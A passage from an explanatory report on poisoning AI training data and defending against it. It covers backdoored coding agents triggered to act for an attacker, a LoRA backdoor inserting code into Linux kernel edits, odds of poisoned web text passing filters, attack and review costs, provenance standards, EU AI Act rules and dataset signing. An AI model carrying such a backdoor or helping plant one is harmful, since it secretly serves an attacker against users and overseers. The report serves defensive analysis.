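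Testing the finished model would be less reliable. Fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from 42.9% to 38.1%, and the larger model's from 54.3% to 47.4%. But Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean fine-tuning also lowered small coding models' scores by about five points, so a drop of this size doesn't indicate poisoned data.

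The researchers then gave both models a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program scores its attempts. The smaller model recovered to 40.9% on SWE-bench and scored 35.6% on a set of command-line tasks, above its original 31.0%. An honest developer could probably have achieved a similar gain by giving the original model the same practice, which it had not had. The larger model was still at 47.3% on SWE-bench, largely because it ran out of time more often. Neither backdoor weakened by more than two points. A company that fine-tunes on a poisoned dataset shouldn't expect later practice on ordinary tasks to remove the backdoor.

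The attack also worked in harnesses absent from the training data, but less reliably. In a separate comparison, the two models' success rates were 97% and 91% in Claude Code, 74% and 77% in an open-source harness called Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex.

Syros and colleagues assume the attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model. An attacker who supplies only data can't choose the training method or add reinforcement learning. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) considers a much weaker attacker, who contributes a small number of examples and controls nothing else. Those examples must also preserve the code's behavior, which restricts the choice of trigger. The agent results are strong evidence of what a dishonest model publisher could do, but weak evidence about a contributor with a few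 dozen examples.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports another test in which the attacker controlled the training. One person at the security company used LoRA to plant a backdoor in five open models, training each on a single GPU for between 14 minutes and a few hours. The models behaved normally until asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and then added the planted code every time. Kernel developers set off this trigger in their daily work, so no attacker needs to insert it. They also review one another's changes, so a reviewer might catch the planted code before it reached users.

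### What carries over to finance and law

The experiments with bad financial and legal advice described by Clarke et al. and Betley et al. measured misalignment on unrelated subjects. They don't show how many poisoned examples would make a bank's model approve bad loans or a law firm's model overlook a clause.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues' experiment with positive and negative texts is closer to a real financial task, because models trained on the Financial PhraseBank make the same judgement about company news. An attacker might use a company's name as the trigger to make the model read bad news about that company as good. The experiment makes such an attack plausible, but the number of poisoned examples needed could be quite different for financial news.

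The vaccine results are a poor guide to contract review. The CUAD dataset has 510 contracts and 41 types of clause, which makes 20,910 combinations, but only about 13,000 labels. In more than a third of the combinations, the correct answer must be that the contract has no such clause. An attacker who wanted the model to overlook one type of clause would be reinforcing an answer the model already gives often. That might take less poisoned data than reversing advice the model gives to almost every patient, but only an experiment could confirm it.

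The coding results depend on a harness that carries out the model's requests, so they are relevant to a bank whose agent can make payments, but much less so to a law firm whose model only drafts letters for a lawyer to read.

### Who gets hurt, and who would notice

The table compares the four fields. Apart from the estimate for medicine, the timings are inferences from how each field works.

| Field | What a wrong output can do | How soon someone might notice | Independent source of truth |
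|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Injure a patient, or delay treatment | Six to 12 months for a subtle bias, by Abtahi and colleagues' estimate | Guidelines, specialists and patient outcomes, which may disagree |
| Code | Destroy data, or give an attacker access | At once for deleted files, perhaps never for a hidden connection | Software tests and records of the commands the agent ran |
| Finance | Lose money, or refuse a good borrower | Minutes for a bad trade, years for a bad loan | Market prices, repayments and company filings |
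| Law | Miss a deadline, or accept a harmful clause | Days if the other side checks, years if nobody does until a dispute | Statutes, court records and the contract itself |

Of the four sectors, coding has the best automatic checks, but they can miss a backdoor. A software test shows whether the agent did what the user asked, and a backdoored agent can do that while also helping the attacker. The evidence would be in the record of the agent's commands, which few people read when the work looks fine. Even a user who finds their files deleted may blame an ordinary mistake by the agent.

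In finance, a lender often finds out whether a model's prediction was right, because the borrower either repays or doesn't. But every lender expects some defaults, so one bad loan doesn't show that the model was tampered with. The lender would have to find a pattern across many loans, and by then it would have lost the money. It would also never learn which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

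Doctors can overrule a medical model's bad advice before it harms anyone, a safeguard that an unsupervised coding agent lacks. This review works best against obvious errors, such as recommending an MRI scan for someone with a pacemaker. A doctor is much more likely to approve an unnecessary ultrasound, and one extra scan probably won't make anyone investigate the model.

A legal model's error is easier to catch when it leaves something to check, such as an invented court case that anyone can look up. If the model overlooks a clause, the lawyer sees only a report that the contract contains no such clause, and may have no reason to read further. A firm could guard against this by having a lawyer reread a random sample of the contracts in which the model found nothing.

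## What does poisoning cost, and what does checking cost?

Published prices for data poisoning start at about $5, but most cover only one or two steps of an attack, and none covers a whole attack on a sector-specific model. An attacker has to produce the bad examples, place them where a dataset maker will pick them up, and get them selected for training. A careful attacker will also want to confirm that they work. The defender's main expense is easier to estimate because it is subject experts' time.

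### The four costs of an attack

Examples take little time or money to produce. Physicians spent two to three minutes on each reference answer they wrote for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla. At that speed, a doctor could write 50 false answers in about two hours, and a language model could write them for pennies.

The cost of placing poisoned examples depends on who the attacker is. A dishonest annotator gets paid for the work. An outsider can open a free account on a dataset hub, or spend $60 on expired domains that an image dataset still lists. Recruiting hundreds of fake patients, as in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, would cost far more.

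Selection is the main obstacle in pretraining, because developers discard most of the web text they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for false comments posted under web pages. They searched 181,857 archived pages for comment sections, swapped poisoned comments into their own copies, and ran the results through the filters used for Olmo 3's pretraining data. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Of the poisoned comments, 71.9% survived the step that extracts text from a page, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

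0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have comments. Even 250 may be too few, because the false comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some websites also block automated posting in ways that aren't visible in an archived page. Graf and colleagues don't give a price in dollars.

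Bad code can get through much more easily. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected code from Poison Fountain, the activist service that feeds flawed material to AI crawlers, and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the public filters built for the coding model StarCoder2, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters mostly check format, so they let through code that looks normal but doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues also found 564 documents from Poison Fountain and similar tools in Common Crawl, and traced one page as far as FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

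Organizations usually select a fine-tuning dataset as a whole, so once a hospital chooses one, most of any poisoned records in it go into training with the rest. An outsider who uploads a dataset to a hub can't know whether any hospital will choose it, while an annotator on a commissioned project is working on a dataset that already has a buyer.

An attacker can privately fine-tune a similar model to confirm that the poisoning works. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 500 to 3,000 trial runs, mostly on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, cost roughly $75 to $150. The testing could be worthwhile, because success with the same number of examples ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which ones were used.

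The upper estimate of $150 looks low. A small run took about three minutes on one H200, an Nvidia AI chip, so 3,000 runs would take 150 hours, and $150 would cover them only at $1 an hour. If the $75 estimate is for 500 runs, the rate is $3 an hour and 3,000 runs would cost $450, which even an attacker with a small budget could still afford.

### Two thousand false articles for five dollars

The best-known price for poisoning comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), who used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles and added them to training data from The Pile, a public pretraining collection. According to a passage from the paper quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation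 took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. The passage doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points.

The $5 figure is consistent with the paper's supplement, which gives a cost of under $100 for 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens. At that rate, 2,000 articles would cost under $4 and contain 1.2 million tokens.

The researchers trained their own 1.3-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models from scratch, then had people judge whether the models' writing on medical topics was harmful. (NYU Langone, where the team is based, wrongly suggested in a summary that they poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.) The 0.001% dose was the smallest that significantly increased harmful answers in the larger model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical models, so a buyer relying on test scores would have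 had no warning.

The $5 paid only for producing the articles. Alber and colleagues put them straight into their own training data, so they had no need to publish them online or get them past anyone's filters. The price also leaves out the computing needed to see the effect. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 4 billion × 104.7 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ operations

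An H100, one of the chips the team used, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, one training run would take about 1,750 hours of chip time and, at $3 an hour, cost more than $5,000. A real attacker could avoid this cost because the victim would pay for the training.

This was a simulated attack on pretraining data, so it is a poor guide to the cost of poisoning a hospital's fine-tuning set. The 2,000 false articles alone outnumber all the examples in a typical *PoisonForge* training set. In a follow-up test more relevant to hospitals, the researchers took a 4-billion-parameter model whose training data contained 0.1% misinformation and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. Its rate of harmful answers didn't fall significantly. A hospital that starts from a poisoned base model therefore can't count on its own good data to fix it. However, the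 models in this experiment had never learned to follow instructions, and commercial models might respond differently.

Alber and colleagues also built a screen for false medical claims. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Their graph had 416,302 links among 21,706 concepts. GPT-4 breaks a passage into claims written as links of this kind, and a program compares each claim with the closest match in the graph. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision).

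That precision depends on a test set of mostly harmful passages. Together with the screen's overall accuracy of 78.1%, the two earlier figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, a dataset of 5,000 records with 50 harmful ones would produce 46 correct flags and about 2,800 false alarms. The researchers designed the screen to check a model's answers, where a false alarm may only delay a reply. A team using it on that training dataset would have to read more than half the records to check the flags.

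### What the published prices cover

Some sellers offer a service called "AI poisoning" that may never affect a model's training. China Media Project (2026) describes a demonstration for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, in which an industry insider bought software on a shopping site and used it to promote an imaginary smartwatch. The software spread fake specifications and reviews across the web. A popular chatbot was recommending the watch within hours, and several were three days later. The chatbots almost certainly found the text by searching the web, as with the hot-dog story that Schneier quotes, which took 20 minutes to write.

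| Year published | Price | What it bought | What it left out | Did anyone train a model on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $60 | Expired domains serving 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M (Carlini and colleagues) | Making the bad images, and confirming the effect | Only in a separate test on the researchers' own machines |
| 2025 | $5 | 2,000 false medical articles (Alber and colleagues) | Placing, selection and computing | Yes, the researchers' own models |
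| 2026 | $75 to $150 | 500 to 3,000 trial runs (Muhamed and colleagues) | Placing, and getting past a buyer's checks | Yes, the researchers' own copies of open models |
| 2026 | $520 to $4,765 for three months | Software or a service that gets chatbots to recommend a product (China Media Project) | Getting the text into any training dataset | No known case |

Adding these rows together would be a mistake because they involve images, web articles, fine-tuning examples and advertising, and no single attacker would need all four. Nobody appears to have published the full price of an attack on a specialist fine-tuning dataset, from writing the records to confirming their effect on the buyer's model.

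### What it costs to read every record

Suppose the hospital group buys 5,000 question-and-answer records and asks a clinician to read all of them, at two minutes each:

5,000 × 2 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours

That is about four weeks of full-time work. Mercor claims on its website an average rate of $86 an hour for its experts, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, the reviewer would earn about $14,300. With Mercor's share added, the hospital group might pay about $21,500.

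In two minutes, a reviewer can read a short answer and decide whether it seems right, but a thorough check takes far longer. Several projects recorded how long their annotators took. The *BanTMedQA* physicians rated answers that others had written. In *MedPAIR* (2025), medical students and other trainees answered exam questions and marked which sentences mattered. Validators for *MRMR* (2025), a dataset covering many academic subjects, checked other people's labels. Medical experts in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) fact-checked individual claims from start to finish, and doctors in *ProMedical* (2026) compared two answers against detailed criteria.

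| Kind of check | Minutes per item | Hours for 5,000 items | Pay at $86 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating an answer (*BanTMedQA*) | 1 | 83 | $7,200 |
| The hospital group's review | 2 | 167 | $14,300 |
| Answering a question and marking sentences (*MedPAIR*) | 3.28 | 273 | $23,500 |
| Checking labels (*MRMR*) | 4 | 333 | $28,700 |
| Fact-checking a claim (*Decide less, communicate more*) | 20 | 1,667 | $143,300 |
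| Comparing two answers in detail (*ProMedical*) | 30 | 2,500 | $215,000 |

Actual pay in these projects was much lower. The *ProMedical* doctors got $4 for each half-hour comparison. The *BanTMedQA* physicians got 5 taka for each rating, so 5,000 ratings would have cost 25,000 taka, or about $200. A hospital may not be able to hire at those rates, because its reviewers need to know the local language, drugs and protocols.

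At two minutes a record, the hospital group spends 167 hours looking for something that an attacker wrote in two hours. The review also finds ordinary faults, which a hospital would want to find even if nobody had tampered with the data. In the *Living Benchmark* project, clinicians removed about a quarter of the fully annotated entries because of such faults. Automated screening could reduce the reading if it raised few enough false alarms.

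### What a random sample can find

Reading a random sample is much cheaper. If 50 of the 5,000 records are poisoned, the chance that the first record drawn is clean is 4,950/5,000. If it is, the chance that the second is also clean is 4,949/4,999, and so on. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned record is therefore

1 − (4,950/5,000 × 4,949/4,999 × 4,948/4,998 × …)

with one fraction for each record in the sample. For 100 records, the answer is 63.8%. For 300, it is 95.5%, and the reading takes ten hours instead of 167.

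These odds get worse as the dataset grows, because an attacker may need hardly any more poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. If 50 of 100,000 records are poisoned, a sample of 300 has only a 14% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% means reading about 5,800 records, which takes more than 190 hours.

A reviewer who draws a poisoned record may also fail to recognise it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps each poisoned example consistent with its label. *SAGE* (2026) notes that such examples survive inspections that would immediately expose a wrong label. A medical answer could be entirely accurate and still contain an odd phrase that serves as a trigger. A reviewer could have read all of Clarke and colleagues' poisoned number lists without finding anything wrong.

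Even plain factual errors can be hard to spot. *MEDEC* (2024), a test of finding and correcting mistakes in clinical notes, found that doctors outperformed language models but still had difficulty with the task. The next table gives the chance that a reviewer notices at least one of the 50 poisoned records, for three levels of skill at recognising them.

| Chance of recognising each poisoned record | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | All 5,000 |
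|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.8% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 99.5% |

The figures in the lower two rows are probably optimistic because they are based on each poisoned record being an independent chance of detection. Records from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a reviewer who misses the first may well miss the rest. Reading similar records side by side could help, since recommending a particular company's painkiller can look like a doctor's preference in one answer but looks suspicious in ten in a row.

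If the reviewer finds a poisoned record, removing it won't make the dataset safe. A sample of 300 contains three of the 50 poisoned records on average, which leaves 47 in the part nobody has read. The hospital group would then have to review the other 4,700 records, which would take another 157 hours, or reject the whole dataset.

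## What do records of origin tell a buyer, and who requires them?

If the hospital group finds one poisoned record among its 5,000, detailed provenance lets it check the other records from the same source instead of reading all of them. But suppliers usually write provenance records themselves, and most of the rules on them are voluntary. The main exception is the EU's AI Act. Its requirements for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027, and they mostly bind the organisation that builds the system rather than its data suppliers.

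### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a common model for provenance called *PROV-DM*. It describes an item's history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a file or a single answer. An activity is something that happens to it, such as scraping or labelling. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. An activity uses some entities and generates others, and one agent can act on behalf of another, as an annotator does for a contractor. Its companion standard, *PROV-O*, puts the same model into a form that programs can read.

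A short record for the hypothetical clinical dataset might look like this:

| Entity | Rows | Activity that generated it | Source entities | Agent responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward notes | 1,100 | Export from the patient-record system | None | The hospital's data team |
| Forum posts | 1,100 | Scrape of a public health forum | None | The research group's scraping program |
| Draft records | 1,100 | Removal of names, and matching of notes to posts | Ward notes and forum posts | A research assistant |
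| Approved records | 1,040 | Writing and review of answers, with 60 records rejected | Draft records | Twelve clinicians, acting for a labelling contractor |
| Published file | 1,000 | Cleaning, with 60 duplicates removed | Approved records | A data engineer |

A buyer can check the arithmetic in the record. Removing 60 duplicates from 1,040 approved records should leave 980, but the published file has 1,000. Either the record is wrong or 20 rows were added to the file after the clinicians had finished. The buyer has good reason to ask which, because 20 rows is twice the standard *PoisonForge* dose for a dataset of this size.

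If an attacker altered forty approved answers without adding any rows, the table wouldn't show it. It also doesn't show which clinician wrote which answer. A more detailed record would have an entry for each row. The entry for row 417 might link the answer to clinician 7, the approval to clinician 3, and the text to one ward note and one forum post.

### Croissant, OASIS and bills of materials

Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets so that software can find and load them. It comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs AI benchmarks. A Croissant file describes a dataset's files, columns and terms of use, and usually doesn't contain the training data itself.

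Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a dataset's name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and list of files. Provenance is optional, and publishers can use the W3C model to record it at any level, from the whole dataset down to a single value. One example in the specification links every image label to the annotator who wrote it, but a Croissant file with no information about annotators is still valid.

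File hashes are optional too. MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers, but advises against them for files that will keep changing, such as this year's share prices. Publishers can also get them wrong. The specification's opening example labels two 32-character values as SHA-256 hashes, which are normally 64 characters long. A program that compared these values with the real files would report a mismatch even if nobody had tampered with the files.

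A second format began with large companies that use data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 members of the Data & Trust Alliance, including American Express, Humana, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote a set of provenance standards published in July 2024. The alliance's policy director called that version "about 80% there". Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat then sponsored a committee at OASIS, a non-profit standards body, to develop the standards further.

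The committee's Data Provenance Metadata 1.0 is a draft dated 7 May 2026, so its required fields can still change. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gave the public until 12 June to respond. The committee had eight voting members when it considered the draft (OASIS, 2026), so few people may have worked through the details, despite broad backing from well-known companies.

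OASIS says its work covers databases, tables and columns. A label on a column could show that clinicians wrote the answers, but a buyer tracing a bad answer needs to know which clinician wrote it. Croissant already provides a way to record that.

A bill of materials lists the components of a finished product, so that a company can find every product affected by a faulty component. The two main formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models and datasets. CycloneDX, from OWASP, added support for machine learning in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added a dataset profile in version 3.0 in 2024.

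| Format | Finest level of detail | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1 | A single value | Basic description and list of files, with provenance optional | Published in January 2026 |
| OASIS Data Provenance Metadata 1.0 | A column | Could change before the final version | Committee draft of May 2026 |
| SPDX 3.0 | Usually a whole dataset | Type of data and originator, among other fields, with collection and cleaning methods optional | Published in 2024 |
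| CycloneDX | Usually a whole dataset | Type and name of each component | Published, with machine-learning support since 2023 |

The formats can complement each other. If a software company learned of a fault in Code Alpaca, it could search its bills of materials for every model trained on that dataset. It would then need row-level records to identify which examples in its merged training files came from Code Alpaca. The search would miss a model if its bill of materials listed only the Magicoder dataset and not the older data it was built from.

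### What 700,000 datasets with metadata amounts to

MLCommons reports that 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata, but this figure doesn't show how many include a history of who handled the data. MLCommons published the figure when it announced version 1.1, which added machine-readable provenance based on the W3C model, so most of the datasets must have received their metadata under earlier versions.

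The first release did include an optional extension for describing labelling and the data's life cycle, according to Google Research's *Croissant*. But many publishers may never have seen those fields, because Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML build Croissant into their sites, and the specification allows such sites to generate the metadata from a dataset's existing description. If the uploader's description leaves out the annotators, the generated metadata will too.

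Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. The ODI, a British data policy institute, also names Encord and HumanSignal, which make labelling software, among the new adopters. Labelling software could make a difference for fine-tuning data because it can record who wrote each answer as it is written.

The best evidence on the quality of dataset documentation comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins and licences of AI training data. In the group's audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) found that popular hosting sites omitted licences more than 70% of the time and that the sites' licence information had an error rate above 50%.

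A later audit from the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. People who turned the sources into datasets often left these restrictions out of the dataset licences.

These audits looked at licences and sources, not tampering. Still, a licence is one of the easiest facts to record about a dataset, and publishers have a legal reason to get it right. If hub pages are this unreliable about licences, a buyer shouldn't assume they are accurate about which contractor labelled the data or what a cleaning script removed.

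### When the supplier writes its own history

The supplier usually writes the record, and better formats don't solve that problem. A vendor that secretly collects answers from a leading AI model can list "expert annotators" as the agent, and the entry will pass any format check. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker who alters metadata also threatens the security of the AI system. An attacker who has changed forty answers on a shared drive may also be able to change the log stored next to them.

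Supporters of provenance records can reply that a false record is still a written statement to a customer. In the Chinese subcontracting case, the main contractor could have stayed silent about the regional firms and campus agents who did the work. If the buyer had required a named agent for each batch, the contractor would have had to disclose them or lie in writing, and a written lie would have been easier to discover and take to court than silence.

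This works only if buyers sometimes check. A buyer could pick ten records at random and ask the supplier for their edit histories and proof that each annotator was paid. An honest supplier with a good system could answer within a day, while one that had filled in the names afterwards would have to forge ten sets of documents.

The saving in a recall can be large. Without row-level provenance, a hospital group that finds a poisoned record in its sample of 300 has to spend another 157 hours reading the rest. If each record has an annotator's identifier and twelve annotators split the work evenly, about 417 records came from the same person:

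417 × 2 minutes = 834 minutes ≈ 14 hours

The group might find nearly all the poisoned records in two days of reading, but it would miss any that the attacker submitted through a second account. If the poison came from the forum or the cleaning script, the group would have to trace the records through those steps instead of sorting by annotator. Removing the bad rows also doesn't repair a model already trained on them. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, an article from the British law firm Penningtons, notes that the remedy is often retraining.

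Row-level records can also reduce annotators' privacy. Croissant's example includes each annotator's age and gender, which a buyer doesn't need for a recall. A code number for each annotator would be enough. The supplier would keep the list of names, and the buyer would have to trust it to do so honestly.

There is little direct evidence of how much provenance records help in practice. IBM tested the Data & Trust Alliance's standards internally and reported that they made its vetting of data more efficient. But IBM helped write the standards, and more efficient vetting doesn't necessarily make it easier to catch or recall poisoned data. Records probably help most when the supplier is honest and the attacker is an outsider or a single annotator. If the supplier is dishonest, the record is mainly useful as evidence afterwards, unless someone independent can confirm it.

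### What the EU's AI Act will require

Lawmakers have postponed the EU AI Act's strictest data rules, which apply to high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028.

According to the National Law Review, a bank's credit-scoring model belongs to the first group and AI in medical devices to the second. The hospital group's model would fall into the second group only if EU law classed it as a device that needs an outside assessment. A law firm's contract-review model or a software company's coding assistant would usually fall outside both groups.

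Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own patients can therefore be a provider. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to manage their training data to suit the system's purpose. The requirement covers the data's origin, how the provider collected it, and preparation such as labelling and cleaning.

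The provider also has to document this. VDE, a German engineering association, says the documentation must include dataset origins, labelling and cleaning procedures, and traceability between versions. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form. The Act doesn't require Croissant or any other format, and it doesn't specify that each row needs its own history. A provider could probably describe a purchased dataset in a few paragraphs, based largely on what the vendor told it.

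*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning attacks, which manipulate training data or pretrained components. The provider has to judge what is appropriate, at least until technical standards or regulators settle it. Some AI products can meet the article's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, but medical devices can't because that law excludes them.

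Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information and help the provider needs to comply. The EU's 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The article doesn't mention datasets. A regulator could reasonably treat a purchased dataset as a component, or paid labelling as a service, but a vendor could argue otherwise. The article would not cover free datasets on a hub under either reading, because even if they count as components, it exempts those published under a free and open-source licence.

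Older systems may also be exempt, because a high-risk system already in use before its deadline comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could launch a credit model in November 2027 and leave its data undocumented for years, though a later round of fine-tuning might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which will matter for public hospitals.

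Since 2 August 2025, a separate rule has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by DATUREX, the summary should be broad in scope "instead of technically detailed". A hospital can use the summary to learn which large collections went into a base model, but not who labelled a particular fine-tuning set.

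### Government guidance and sector regulators

The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners gives more practical detail than the AI Act, but it isn't binding. The US cybersecurity agency's notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (CISA, 2025), only encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

The NSA guidance recommends a signed provenance database where people can add entries but can't change existing ones unnoticed. Each lasting change to the data gets a new entry describing it. In the clinical example, the forty altered answers would then appear beside the approved versions, unless the attacker could bypass the database. The next step would be to check the database's certificate before each training run and stop the run if the check fails.

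The guidance also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a vendor that has never looked for poisoned examples can truthfully sign it. A buyer would learn more by asking what checks the vendor ran, on how many records, and what it found.

Newer experiments by Souly's and Clarke's teams suggest that adding clean data does little against a backdoor and can even strengthen one. This conflicts with another of the guidance's recommendations, which is to outnumber a few poisoned examples with clean data so that the model "forgets" them. Extra data may still dilute an attack without a trigger, such as the one on vaccine advice.

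Sector regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI data. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration names data poisoning as a threat and asks manufacturers to describe where their data came from. In the UK, financial, privacy and competition regulators apply five general principles, including security and accountability, according to Penningtons. A bank could reasonably infer from these principles that it should know where its data came from, but they don't require a record.

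EU banks face firmer rules on technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks' contracts with these suppliers to cover data integrity, and to include audit rights when the service supports a critical function. But the act defines these services as provided "on an ongoing basis", so it could well cover a vendor that labels new loan records every month but may not cover the one-off sale of a finished dataset.

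### Warranties and audit rights

Buyers have to negotiate contract terms where the law leaves gaps. Penningtons recommends contracts with duties on data handling, warranties of data integrity, rights to audit or request documents, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a clear allocation of liability. The firm also suggests keeping a register of every dataset's origins.

A vendor's general promise that the data "has integrity" would be hard to enforce. The buyer might have to prove that someone tampered with the data before delivery and that the tampering caused the model's behaviour, and even a specialist can struggle to tell poisoning from an ordinary mistake. A promise about the record of origin is easier to test. If the vendor warrants that every row has a genuine annotator identifier and that nobody changed an answer after approval without logging it, the buyer can show a breach with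 one counterexample.

Audit rights need to extend to subcontractors. In the Chinese order, a buyer who could inspect only the main contractor might have found invoices from regional firms, but not the students and scripts that produced the answers. The buyer could require the contractor to name each subcontractor in advance and to include the same audit clause in its contracts with them.

The liability limit can matter as much as the warranty. At the Beijing developer's budget of about $7 an item, 5,000 records would cost $35,000. If the contract limits damages to the purchase price, having experts reread the whole dataset could use up $21,500, leaving $13,500 to cover retraining, legal fees and any harm to patients.

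Users of free datasets usually cannot negotiate warranties. Creative Commons licences, which cover many public datasets, normally exclude them. A hospital that downloads such a dataset and later finds it poisoned will probably have to bear the whole cost.

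## What does signing a dataset prove?

A valid signature on a dataset proves that the holder of a particular key vouched for exactly those files, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the answers in the dataset are correct, or that the files were free of poisoned data when the key-holder signed them. Several developers sign their AI models, but signed datasets seem to be rare.

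### From one hash to a tree of hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one dose in the file from 5 mg to 50 mg gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a buyer who has the correct hash can detect any change to a download.

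A Merkle tree can show which record in a dataset changed, while a single hash of the whole file can't. To build the tree, a program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash, called the root, is left.

The example below has eight records and a toy hash simple enough to check by hand. Each record has an invented two-digit hash. The combined hash of two records is the last two digits of 3 × left hash + 7 × right hash. Records 1 and 2 have hashes 15 and 45, so 3 × 15 + 7 × 45 = 360, and their combined hash is 60.

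| Level of the tree | Original hashes | After someone changes the label on record 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 to 8 | 15, 45, 83, 27, 60, 91, 34, 78 | 15, 45, 83, 27, 60, 52, 34, 78 |
| Pairs | 60, 38, 17, 48 | 60, 38, 44, 48 |
| Groups of four | 46, 87 | 46, 68 |
| Root | 47 | 14 |

The new label changes one hash at every level. Anyone with both trees can find the altered record by starting at the root and following the hashes that differ. In a tree of 5,000 records, the search takes at most 13 steps.

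A seller can also use the tree to prove that record 6 belongs to the dataset with root 47 without showing the buyer any other record. The seller provides record 6 and three hashes: 60 for record 5, 48 for records 7 and 8, and 46 for records 1 to 4. The buyer hashes record 6, gets 91, and works upwards:

60 and 91 give 17

17 and 48 give 87

46 and 87 give 47

The result matches the root, so the record is in the dataset. A false record could easily pass this test with the toy hash, but not with SHA-256. The proof needs 13 hashes for a dataset of 5,000 records and only 20 for a million.

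### Signatures and public logs

A hash gives no protection if an attacker can replace it along with the file. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the root hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker who changes a record also changes the root hash, and can't sign the new one without the private key.

The publisher has to keep the private key safe, and the buyer has to know whose public key to trust. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, makes both easier. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signer proves their identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. This leaves no long-lived key for an attacker to steal.

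Sigstore also records the signature in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The signer gets a proof that the entry is in the log, much like the proof for record 6. If someone takes over a hospital's account and signs a false dataset, the hospital can find the unexpected entry, but only if it checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for its signing tool, advises signers to monitor the log for their own names.

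### The OpenSSF manifest

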